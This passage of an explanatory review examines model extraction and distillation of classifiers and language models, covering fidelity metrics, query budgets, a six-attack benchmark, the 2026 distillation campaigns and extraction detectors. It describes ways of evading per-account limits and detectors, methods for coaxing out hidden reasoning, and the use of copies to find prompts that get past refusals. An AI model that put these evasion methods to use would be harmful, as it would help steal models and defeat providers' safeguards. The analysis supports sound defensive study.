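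Gaikwad accepts that an attacker who chooses queries does equally well under both rules when there is only one feature, but argues that a gap remains for harder models and distributions. The proof supports the $d/\varepsilon$ rate for attackers who draw random inputs, but for attackers who choose their inputs, the rate remains one author's claim in a preprint. The seven-task experiment doesn't test it either, because no target abstained.

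The width of the abstention zone also matters. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the service declines the 30% nearest the boundary, a refusal shows only that the boundary is within 0.15. An attacker who knows the exact width could find the edge of the zone and calculate the boundary from it. An attacker who doesn't know it gets the faster rate only if the zone is about as narrow as the error they will accept.

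### Random replies

Partly random replies also limit fidelity. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, studied networks that process inputs as sequences of pulses. At each of ten time steps, a pixel sends a pulse with a probability equal to its brightness, so the same image can receive different labels from one query to the next.

No surrogate can fully agree with such a target. If the target labels an image "3" in 70% of replies and "8" in 30%, the best possible copy always answers "3" and agrees 70% of the time. The average of this limit over all inputs is the target's output consistency:

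$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_c\, p_c(x)\big]$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability that one query returns class $c$. For the spiking digit classifier, $C$ was 99.7% on ordinary digits and 63.6% on random pixels. Dividing a copy's fidelity by $C$ shows how much of the achievable agreement it reached. Across three image datasets and four attacks, copies of spiking networks agreed with their targets on random pixels 38% less often than copies of conventional networks did. After this correction the difference was 8%.

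An attacker can remove much of the randomness by repeating queries. If each reply in a two-class task is right 80% of the time, the most common of five replies is right 94% of the time. Moshruba and Parsa tested this on MNIST with the method Papernot and colleagues used against MetaMind. The attacker had 102,400 queries in every case, so sending each image five times allowed at most 20,480 different images.

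| Target and attacker | Fidelity on test digits | Agreement on random pixels, as a share of $C$ | Altered digits that the target misread as the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 96.1% | 60.0% | 11.4% |
| Spiking network, one query per image | 90.3% | 59.5% | 1.9% |
| Spiking network, five queries per image | 90.2% | 65.8% | 12.0% |

Repeating the queries restored the copy's ability to produce adversarial examples that make the target choose a particular wrong class, without increasing the total number of queries, but it did not improve fidelity on ordinary digits. Randomness in the replies can't explain this gap, since the target was almost perfectly consistent on those digits, and Moshruba and Parsa leave its cause open. Copies of the spiking networks trained on the other two datasets showed no such general loss of fidelity on ordinary images, so the digit result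 may be particular to that target. Repetition also works only if the service draws new random numbers each time, because an attacker learns nothing from repeating a query that always gets the same reply.

### What counts as a query

Oksuz and colleagues' rule is to state whether a query count covers outside requests or evaluations of the model. The distinction matters a good deal for LIME and some versions of SHAP, which run the model on many altered copies of an input to explain one prediction. If a service uses 1,000 altered copies, an attacker who requests 500 explanations has made 500 outside requests and caused about 500,000 evaluations of the model.

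The choice also affects comparisons between attacks. Magara and colleagues follow the earlier work on Autolycus in counting a prediction and its explanation as one query. With equal budgets, Autolycus therefore received explanations that CUTPURSE did not, yet CUTPURSE still had higher fidelity on average. If the budget had counted evaluations of the model, Autolycus would have had to make far fewer requests.

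A provider that wants to limit customers would naturally count requests, but counting model evaluations shows how many queries an attacker would need to produce an explanation alone. An attacker who sees only predictions can send the 1,000 altered inputs and fit LIME's simple model to the replies. Oksuz and colleagues point out that attacks using explanations of this kind can therefore continue after a service stops offering its own. The attacker would then need 1,000 requests per explanation instead of one.

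## What do fidelity and query budgets mean for language models?

Both fidelity and the query budget are harder to define when the reply is text. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so an evaluator can check whether the copy and the target chose the same one. A language model asked for the capital of Australia could give several good replies, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or a paragraph explaining why it isn't Sydney, and no two of these have the same wording.

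A copy's long replies almost never match its target's word for word. If the copy chose the same token as its target 99% of the time, independently at each step, a 500-token reply would be identical in only 0.7% of cases ($0.99^{500}$).

The target often doesn't match itself either, because most services pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, compared two ChatGPT replies to each prompt. When one reply contained a list, the other did too 83% of the time, compared with 55% for a summary paragraph. As with the spiking networks, the target's agreement with itself is a rough upper limit on how closely a copy can match it.

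### What evaluators measure instead

Evaluators have replaced label agreement with measures that compare the texts, the answers to multiple-choice questions or the models' probabilities.

Token-overlap F1 is a simple way to compare texts. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the copy's words that appear in the target's reply and the share of the target's words that appear in the copy's. Suppose the target writes "The capital is Canberra". A copy that writes "The capital is Sydney" shares three of the four words and scores 0.75. A copy that writes "Canberra" has shares of 1 and 0.25 and scores 0.4, although only this copy has the right answer.

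BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. It uses a separate language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, matches it with the most similar token in the other reply, and averages the similarities in both directions. Even unrelated texts get fairly high raw scores, so evaluators often rescale using the average score $b$ of unrelated texts:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{raw score} - b}{1 - b}$$

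If $b$ is 0.80, a raw score of 0.87 becomes 0.35. Identical texts score 1, unrelated texts score about 0, and negative scores are possible. BERTScore gives credit for "physician" where the target wrote "doctor", but it also scores "the dose is 5 mg" and "the dose is 50 mg" as very similar.

With multiple-choice questions, the evaluator counts how often both models pick the same option. This is label agreement, so the earlier limits and the correction for chance still apply. It doesn't measure how a model writes, including its tone, its refusals and whether it can produce a coherent paragraph. Often the model writes nothing, because the evaluator only calculates which option has the highest probability under the model.

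Someone who can see both models' probabilities can compare them directly. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the target's next-token probabilities $p$ and the copy's $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the target gives "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, and the copy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both models rank "Canberra" first, so their labels agree, but the divergence is 0.23 instead of zero. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.31, so papers need to state which direction they use. An attacker with a text-only interface can't calculate either figure. The measure can also miss errors that build up over a long reply, because evaluators usually calculate it on existing text rather than text the copy generates.

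### Queries or tokens

One query to a film-review classifier returns at most one bit of information. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), one query to DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, returned 6,131 tokens of reasoning on average. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most 15.6 bits, so a reply of that length could carry up to 96,000 bits. The true amount is far smaller because most tokens are predictable, but the counting argument that gave a minimum number of queries for classifiers still gives almost no useful minimum for language models.

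Customers can also get around a limit on queries by putting many inputs in each one. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) sent 67,349 sentences, one at a time, to copy a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. A customer of a general-purpose language model could paste fifty sentences into each prompt and collect the same number of labels in about 1,350 requests. This would do little to get around a limit on tokens.

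An attacker may receive far fewer tokens than the model generates. OpenAI charges GPT-5.4 mini customers for reasoning tokens but shows them only a summary. Zhang and his co-authors found that the summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens and were typically about a quarter as long as the reasoning. An attacker can also get tokens without querying the model. Gudibande's team trained on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

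Researchers also use very different shares of the text they collect. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a reasoning model on just 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini, but they first sent Gemini 59,029 questions, about 59 times as many. They favoured questions with long reasoning when choosing the 1,000, so they had to see Gemini's replies before they could choose.

Tokens are probably the better main unit for language models, because they track how much text the attacker receives, and packing many questions into one prompt does little to lower the count. A budget should still state the number of requests and whether the token count includes hidden reasoning. The number of different questions is less informative than it may seem. In *OpenThoughts*, an open project to build training data for reasoning models, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found that collecting up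 to 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting one answer each to more questions.

### Six attacks on the same model

The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues compares six attacks on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Every surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model of the same family. The target always chose its most probable next token, which removed the randomness. It wrote at most 1,536 tokens per reply, so 10,000 queries returned at most 15.4 million tokens.

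Most attacks drew their prompts from a pool of 100,000, of which 80% were messages that people had sent to chatbots and 20% came from eleven public collections of questions. The attacks differ in how they choose prompts and how they train:

- SeqKD trains the copy on the target's complete replies.
- Model Leeching puts prompts into templates and keeps only the bare answer from each reply.
- QEDKS expands a few starting questions with templates and follow-up questions, then trains on complete replies.
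- SODA starts from the SeqKD copy and trains it to prefer the target's replies to its own.
- LoRD repeatedly generates replies from the copy and uses the target's replies to guide which ones it should favour.
- GAD trains the copy against another model that tries to tell its replies from the target's.

Liu and colleagues define capability as the average accuracy on six tests, each with equal weight:

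$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6} a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the share of correct answers on test $t$. Five of the six tests are multiple-choice and cover science (ARC-Challenge), general knowledge (MMLU), common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande) and resistance to popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The sixth, GSM8K, has school mathematics problems for which the copy must write out an answer and get the number exactly right.

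Fidelity is the average rescaled BERTScore F1 between the copy's replies and the target's on 3,000 prompts that no attack used for training. Liu and colleagues drew these prompts from the same pool as the training prompts, in the same proportions. Answering a maths problem correctly but in different words from the target can therefore raise a copy's capability without raising its fidelity much.

They ran all six attacks with 1,000 queries and four of them with 100 and 10,000 as well.

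| Attack | Capability, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| LoRD | – | 57.41% | – | – | 0.289 | – |
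| GAD | – | 55.80% | – | – | 0.148 | – |

Only SODA's capability rose with each increase in the query budget, by a total of 0.58 points as the number of queries grew a hundredfold. No attack's fidelity rose meaningfully. SeqKD's capability barely changed between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, while its fidelity fell by more than half. Model Leeching had almost the best capability at 1,000 queries and by far the lowest fidelity.

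The averages hide large differences between tests. At 1,000 queries, GAD had the lowest average but scored highest on school mathematics, at 86.05%. It scored only 35.10% on MMLU. Model Leeching scored highest on MMLU, at 63.35%, but about seven points below SeqKD on school mathematics.

Small differences in the table may mean little. For a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained another SeqKD copy of the same target with 1,000 queries. It scored 58.29% for capability and 0.374 for fidelity, compared with 61.10% and 0.337 in the table, and they don't explain the difference. QEDKS's decline of 2.2 points could be similar variation, but the falls in fidelity for SeqKD, SODA and Model Leeching are much too large to be explained that way.

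### Why fidelity might fall

The copies probably resembled the target before the attacks began. SeqKD adjusts the copy's weights once for every 32 replies, so 100 queries allow only three or four small adjustments. The fidelity of 0.343 and accuracy of 60.70% after so little training are probably close to what the surrogate would have scored before the attack, but the benchmark doesn't report this zero-query baseline. Its experiments on defences used a different surrogate, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. After SeqKD trained it on 1,000 unaltered replies from a larger Qwen model, its fidelity was −0.019. Much of the 0.34 for the Llama copies may therefore come from their starting point.

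SeqKD's collapse at 10,000 queries looks like a training fault. Its training prompts and the test prompts came from the same pool, so thousands of extra replies should have brought the copy closer to the target. Instead, the copy became more repetitive, with the share of four-token sequences that had already appeared in the same reply rising from 12% at 1,000 queries to 46% at 10,000. SODA showed the same pattern, but it starts from the SeqKD copy and could have inherited the problem.

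Liu and colleagues used the same training settings at every budget and always kept the final version of the copy, so ten times as many replies meant about ten times as many weight adjustments, roughly 313 instead of 31. They don't identify what caused the repetition. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) gives an example of how the training set-up can spoil a model's output. Small models trained only on a larger model's reasoning often wrote more reasoning when asked for a summary. Keeping the ordinary request for a summary in the training prompts avoided this without extra data.

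Capability could hold up because five of the six tests don't require the copy to generate text. In those five, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the copy assigns to the options, so a copy that falls into loops when it generates text can still rank the options correctly.

Model Leeching's fidelity fell for a different reason. It trained on short answers, and the more it trained, the more its replies resembled those answers instead of the target's full explanations. QEDKS used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data but trained on complete replies, and its fidelity stayed at 0.35. QEDKS may have failed to improve because it built its prompts from a few starting questions, only three in the 1,000-query run, while most of the test prompts were ordinary chat messages.

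These results limit what a fidelity curve can show, but they don't mean that extra queries harm an attacker. An attacker with 10,000 replies can train on 1,000 and discard the rest. If $F(b)$ is the fidelity of the copy trained on $b$ replies, the best fidelity available with a budget $B$ is

$$F^*(B) = \max_{b \le B} F(b)$$

This can't fall as the budget grows, and for SeqKD it stays at 0.343 at all three budgets. The attacker needs some way of comparing the copies to choose the best one, but anyone reading the replies would notice that nearly half of the text was repetition.

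$F^*$ still describes only one training method, and a better one would probably raise the whole curve, as better methods did for image classifiers. A provider who concludes from SeqKD's flat results that 10,000 queries are no more dangerous than 100 is assuming that attackers will repeat the same mistakes.

### Copying the style first

Early attacks on language models gave more regular curves, partly because the targets still returned labels or short answers. Krishna's targets were all versions of BERT, a model Google had released publicly, that their developers had trained further for a single task. The attacker also started from BERT, but had no data for the task and sent either random words or text from Wikipedia. The table shows the results for Wikipedia text, with costs estimated from Google's prices.

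| Task | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

Asking fifty times as many yes-or-no questions raised agreement by 12 points and accuracy by 6. Across all the tasks, accuracy usually rose with the budget and then levelled off. No copy trained on Wikipedia text lost more than 0.4 points of accuracy from one budget to the next.

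One target picked out the words in a passage that answered a question, so Krishna and colleagues measured agreement with token-overlap F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also trained the target five times with different random choices to see how much the versions would agree. On real questions, the five versions averaged 90.4 with one another, higher than the 86.6 between the copy and its target. On nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages, the five versions averaged only 53.0, while the copy's agreement with its target was 59.2. The copy had therefore learned some behavior specific to that target, which another model trained on the same data would not share.

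By 2023 many developers were training openly available models on ChatGPT's replies, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. The copies resembled ChatGPT steadily more as the amount of training data grew.

| Comparison with ChatGPT's reply | Untrained LLaMA | 20 million tokens | 80 million | 150 million | Second ChatGPT reply |
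|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's replies at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the 13-billion-parameter model's score on factual questions fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Its replies had ChatGPT's confident tone and layout but contained more errors. Fidelity rose while capability fell, the reverse of what happened to the SeqKD copy in 2026.

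Training for a narrow skill worked much better. About 6,000 generated questions and answers in the style of the factual test raised the same model's score from 20 to 27, closing more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that training on another model's replies mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that copying a much stronger model would require either a better starting model or an enormous amount of data.

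### Learning from written reasoning

Training on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its answer, gave different results. Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much stronger starting model than those available in early 2023, on their 1,000 selected Gemini traces. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem American school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, while Gemini scored 60.0%. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

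The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on 1,000 traces chosen at random gave 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which was only one more problem correct than training on the 1,000 selected traces. With so few problems, training on the full set could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better than training on the selected traces. Only 53.6% of the selected traces reached a correct answer, so the copy was learning how to work through problems more than it was learning the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the starting model could already reason and that the traces brought this out. Gudibande's team had made a similar argument about knowledge.

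Guha's group found that more data did help. The results of a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, improved as the number of training traces grew from 316 to 31,600. Their successive models scored 14.3% on the same competition with 17,000 examples, 29.3% with 114,000, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. These gains can't be attributed to the amount of data alone, because the question sources and selection methods also improved.

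Copying a weaker model may produce a more capable student. DeepSeek-R1 outperformed QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, by 23 points on a test built from Indian engineering entrance questions and by smaller margins on two other tests. But students that learned mathematics or code from QwQ-32B scored two to three points higher on average than those that learned from R1, so Guha and colleagues used QwQ-32B for their final dataset.

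Companies often hide reasoning traces to make their models harder to copy. Zhang and his co-authors tested whether this works by training student models on artificial traces, generated without access to the hidden ones. For R1, whose real traces are public, the artificial traces had a token-overlap F1 of about 53 out of 100 with the real ones. They were still useful for training. A small Llama model scored 52.4% on a set of mathematics problems after training on artificial traces for GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 16.4% after training on that model's answers and reasoning summaries. Training on answers alone lowered one student's score on the same problems from 71.2% to 61.0%.

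### Capability or fidelity as the aim

Many researchers treat capability as the attacker's real goal. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* describes functionality extraction, one of its main categories, as copying a model's capabilities. Zhang and colleagues judge success by the student's test results and treat the overlap between real and artificial traces as a secondary check. By this standard, a copy that solves the same problems in its own words succeeds no matter how low its fidelity is.

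A distiller may prefer low fidelity. *TraceForge* (2026) links weaker results on coding tasks to traces whose style and format don't suit the student. Its method therefore produces traces that resemble those of the student's model family, and it measures that resemblance separately from the student's test results.

Model Leeching produced a copy with 61.05% capability and a fidelity of 0.073, but copies that received only 100 queries were just as capable and had barely changed from the 8B model they started from. The high capability may only reflect abilities the 8B model already had. Anyone who counts a low-fidelity copy as a successful theft needs to show that it gained capability from the target.

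For classifiers, a limit on fidelity also limits accuracy, because the copy's accuracy can't exceed its label agreement with the target plus the target's error rate. Low text similarity doesn't limit accuracy in this way, since two correct answers can share few words. A provider worried about a copy's capability should measure how often the copy and the target reach the same final answer on a set of problems. The same bound then holds, at least for those problems.

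Fidelity matters more to an attacker who plans to use the copy against the target, as Papernot and colleagues did with MetaMind. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) describes the same kind of attack on a BERT-based service. Against a chatbot, the attacker would use the copy to look for prompts that get past the target's refusals. The copy then has to refuse the same requests as the target, which average similarity over ordinary chat messages doesn't measure. Copies do pick up some of this behaviour. Gudibande's copies became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's replies, which often decline questionable requests. A tester evaluating this risk would compare the two models' refusals on requests near the limit of what the target accepts.

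Fidelity also matters to a provider who wants to prove where a copy came from. The provider has to find behaviour that the copy shares with the target and that independently built models lack. Liu and colleagues found that a test based on multiple-choice answers did not consistently rank copies above unrelated models, so ordinary agreement isn't enough. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) tries to determine whether each sentence of a distilled model's reasoning more likely comes from the teacher or from the student's existing habits. An attacker who wants only capability has good reason to discard the target's phrasing, because it could later serve as evidence.

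## Can a provider hold an attacker to a query budget?

A provider can easily cut off an account after a set number of queries, but an attacker can open more accounts. To hold the attacker to a budget, the provider has to work out which accounts the attacker controls. The distillation campaigns that companies and governments described in 2026 suggest this is hard. Other defences try to recognise extraction, make queries more expensive or make replies less useful for training. Published tests haven't yet shown that any of them keeps a determined attacker within a fixed number of queries.

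### Limits per account and limits per attacker

If each account can make $b$ queries and the attacker controls $n$ accounts, the attacker's budget is $nb$, but the provider directly sets only $b$. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, attackers made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would have stopped the busiest accounts but would not have affected an account with average use.

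A lower limit makes the attack more expensive. If an account costs the attacker $c$ to set up and each reply costs $p$, the average cost per reply is

$$p + \frac{c}{b}$$

At five dollars per account, 24,000 accounts would cost $120,000, or about three quarters of a cent per exchange. Cutting the limit to 100 queries would raise this to 160,000 accounts and $800,000, but it would also cut off every honest customer who needs more than 100 queries. The provider can instead use identity checks to try to raise $c$, the cost per account.

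Later campaigns spread their traffic even more thinly. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a much heavier campaign by Alibaba.

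| Campaign | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, disclosed in February | over 16 million | about 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 860 in one day |
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56, or 5.6 a day |
| OpenAI's two-day spike | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 4 |

No practical limit on individual accounts would have stopped the last two, since many ordinary customers send more than six requests a day.

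When a provider has no limit per attacker, the attacker's budget is effectively the query rate multiplied by the time the provider takes to notice and act. At Alibaba's peak rate, a delay of five and a half days would have let through as many exchanges as all the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February combined. The campaign against OpenAI began slowly on 1 July, and the company says it had fully disrupted it by 28 July.

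### What companies and governments claim

Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges it disclosed in February to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. It says that it linked the accounts to the three firms through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and that other companies sometimes saw the same actors on their own platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the firm's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

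This evidence is specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic describes its records without publishing them. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, since it cites the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

By September, Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total. Anthropic also says it found in its own research that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can produce large gains in capability, but it gives no figures.

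Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google inferred from the range of questions that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but it doesn't name the attackers or say how many accounts they used. The number of prompts is less than twice the 59,029 questions that the team behind the *s1* reasoning model sent to Gemini for research, so a provider can't tell theft from research by volume alone.

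The US government's accusations are the broadest. In April, the White House science office issued a memorandum that, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies claim that these firms have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware, but their summary gives no evidence for this.

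The agencies list the models each firm allegedly copied, but at least one list conflicts with the dates they give. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or a longer period. Either way, the advisory is better evidence of what the US government believes than of which data each model was trained on.

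OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The attackers manipulated conversations so that the models would reproduce the reasoning visibly. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. The company later found similar prompts across a group of more than 15,000 users. It attributes a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but doesn't know whether everyone involved worked for the same organisation.

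Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the campaign to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI didn't say how many attempts succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. The 16,000 requests are therefore a count of attempts, not of stolen replies.

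Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't publish their accounts until September, so the denial doesn't address the details in them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time of the denial that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

### Identity checks and pooled limits

A provider that can link accounts can give them one shared query limit. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in matching patterns at coordinated times. If it had recognised those accounts as one customer early on, an ordinary limit would have covered all of them.

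Identity checks make it easier to link accounts and make new ones more expensive. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says attackers exploited most often. OpenAI has strengthened its controls on new accounts and banned or restricted fraudulent ones. Neither company has published how much these measures reduced the number of queries an attacker can make.

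The available evidence suggests that attackers recover quickly from account bans. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several firms used the same resellers. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Linking accounts in such a network shows that they share a reseller, but not which customer sent each request.

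Resellers also use stolen credentials that belong to real companies, so a check may confirm a genuine identity while someone else sends the queries. Banning the account then cuts off the victim. Identity checks also burden honest customers, who have to hand over documents, wait for approval or do without the service if they can't prove who they are. Pooling can also join people who only look connected, such as students on one university network.

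Cloud platforms and other intermediaries sell access to the same models, so an attacker can use up an allowance in one place and continue in another. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries compare their records. The agencies also suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. Many honest customers would fit both descriptions, including a company moving an existing product to a new provider.

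### Recognising extraction from the queries

Detectors look for patterns in what a customer sends. Three well-known ones are PRADA, SEAT and MMD.

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures how far each new input lies from the closest earlier input that received the same label. For ordinary inputs, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many early attacks generated new queries by shifting earlier ones by a fixed amount, as Papernot and colleagues did with handwritten digits, which makes the distances cluster. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances deviate too far from a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues reported that it detected all the earlier attacks they tested, with no false alarms.

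SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) cuts off accounts that send too many pairs of similar inputs. It measures similarity with an encoder, a network that turns each input into a list of numbers and is trained to give an image and its altered versions nearly the same list. Zhang and colleagues reported that SEAT raised the cost of extraction by 3.8 to 16 times, even when attackers tried to avoid detection.

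MMD, short for maximum mean discrepancy, compares whole groups of queries. An encoder $\phi$ turns each query into a list of numbers, and the detector measures the distance between the average list for ordinary traffic, $P$, and the average for the traffic under test, $Q$:

$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \big\| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\phi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\phi(x)] \big\|$$

Liu and colleagues tested all three detectors on queries to a language model in their October 2026 benchmark. They divided the queries into batches of 50 and set each detector's threshold using 16 batches of ordinary traffic. They tested the detectors on 20 batches from each of two attacks, SeqKD and QEDKS, and on four more batches of ordinary traffic. SeqKD's queries were mostly real chatbot messages, while QEDKS generated its own from templates and follow-up questions.

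| Detector | SeqKD batches detected | QEDKS batches detected | Ordinary batches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

MMD and SEAT detected every batch of formulaic queries and almost none of the natural ones. PRADA and SEAT each flagged one SeqKD batch, which is no better than chance, because Liu and colleagues set the thresholds to flag about 5% of ordinary traffic. PRADA's designers built it for classifiers and altered images, so its failure is unsurprising. Shuze Liu and Yushun Dong, who co-wrote the benchmark, also helped to develop MMD, and Dong helped to develop QEDKS, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful.

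Four ordinary batches are too few to measure the false alarm rate. A detector that flagged half of all ordinary batches would still flag none of the four about 6% of the time. If the rate is 5%, a customer who sends 1,000 queries, or 20 batches, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). If one batch in a hundred comes from an attacker, even a detector that catches every attack raises about five false alarms for each real one. A provider can reduce this problem by requiring several alarms before it acts, but the attacker makes more queries in the meantime.

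The campaigns of 2026 are also a problem for detectors that examine one account at a time. OpenAI's spike averaged four requests per user, too few to fill a batch of 50. Moonshot's relayed traffic averaged just over one batch per account in ten days. The provider has to group the accounts before it can test their queries, so it again has to work out which accounts are linked.

Mixing traffic also weakens the signal. If a share $\lambda$ of a batch comes from an attacker and the rest is ordinary, the distance shrinks in proportion:

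$$\text{MMD}\big(P,\; (1-\lambda)P + \lambda Q\big) = \lambda \cdot \text{MMD}(P, Q)$$

If only 10% of the traffic comes from the attack, the distance is a tenth of what it would be if all of it did. Random variation between batches shrinks only with the square root of batch size, so detection needs about 100 times as many queries (5,000 instead of 50) to be equally reliable.

Providers also use evidence that these detectors do not. Anthropic says it looks for coordination between accounts and for attempts to obtain its models' reasoning. Google says it recognised the campaign against it in real time. But neither company reports its false alarms or, understandably, the attacks it missed.

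### Why better detectors can't guarantee success

A detector that lets through only random-looking queries might offer a route to provable security by making extraction impractical for some models. An attacker who can choose related inputs can copy a small decision tree efficiently, but nobody knows an efficient way to copy every such tree from random inputs.

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2022), Karchmer studied observational defences, which are algorithms that analyse a customer's queries to decide whether the customer is extracting the model. Such a defence is complete if it lets honest customers use the model freely, and sound if it catches everyone who would otherwise succeed in copying it. Karchmer proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient observational defence can be sound and also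 meet a basic form of completeness for models that a small decision tree can compute.

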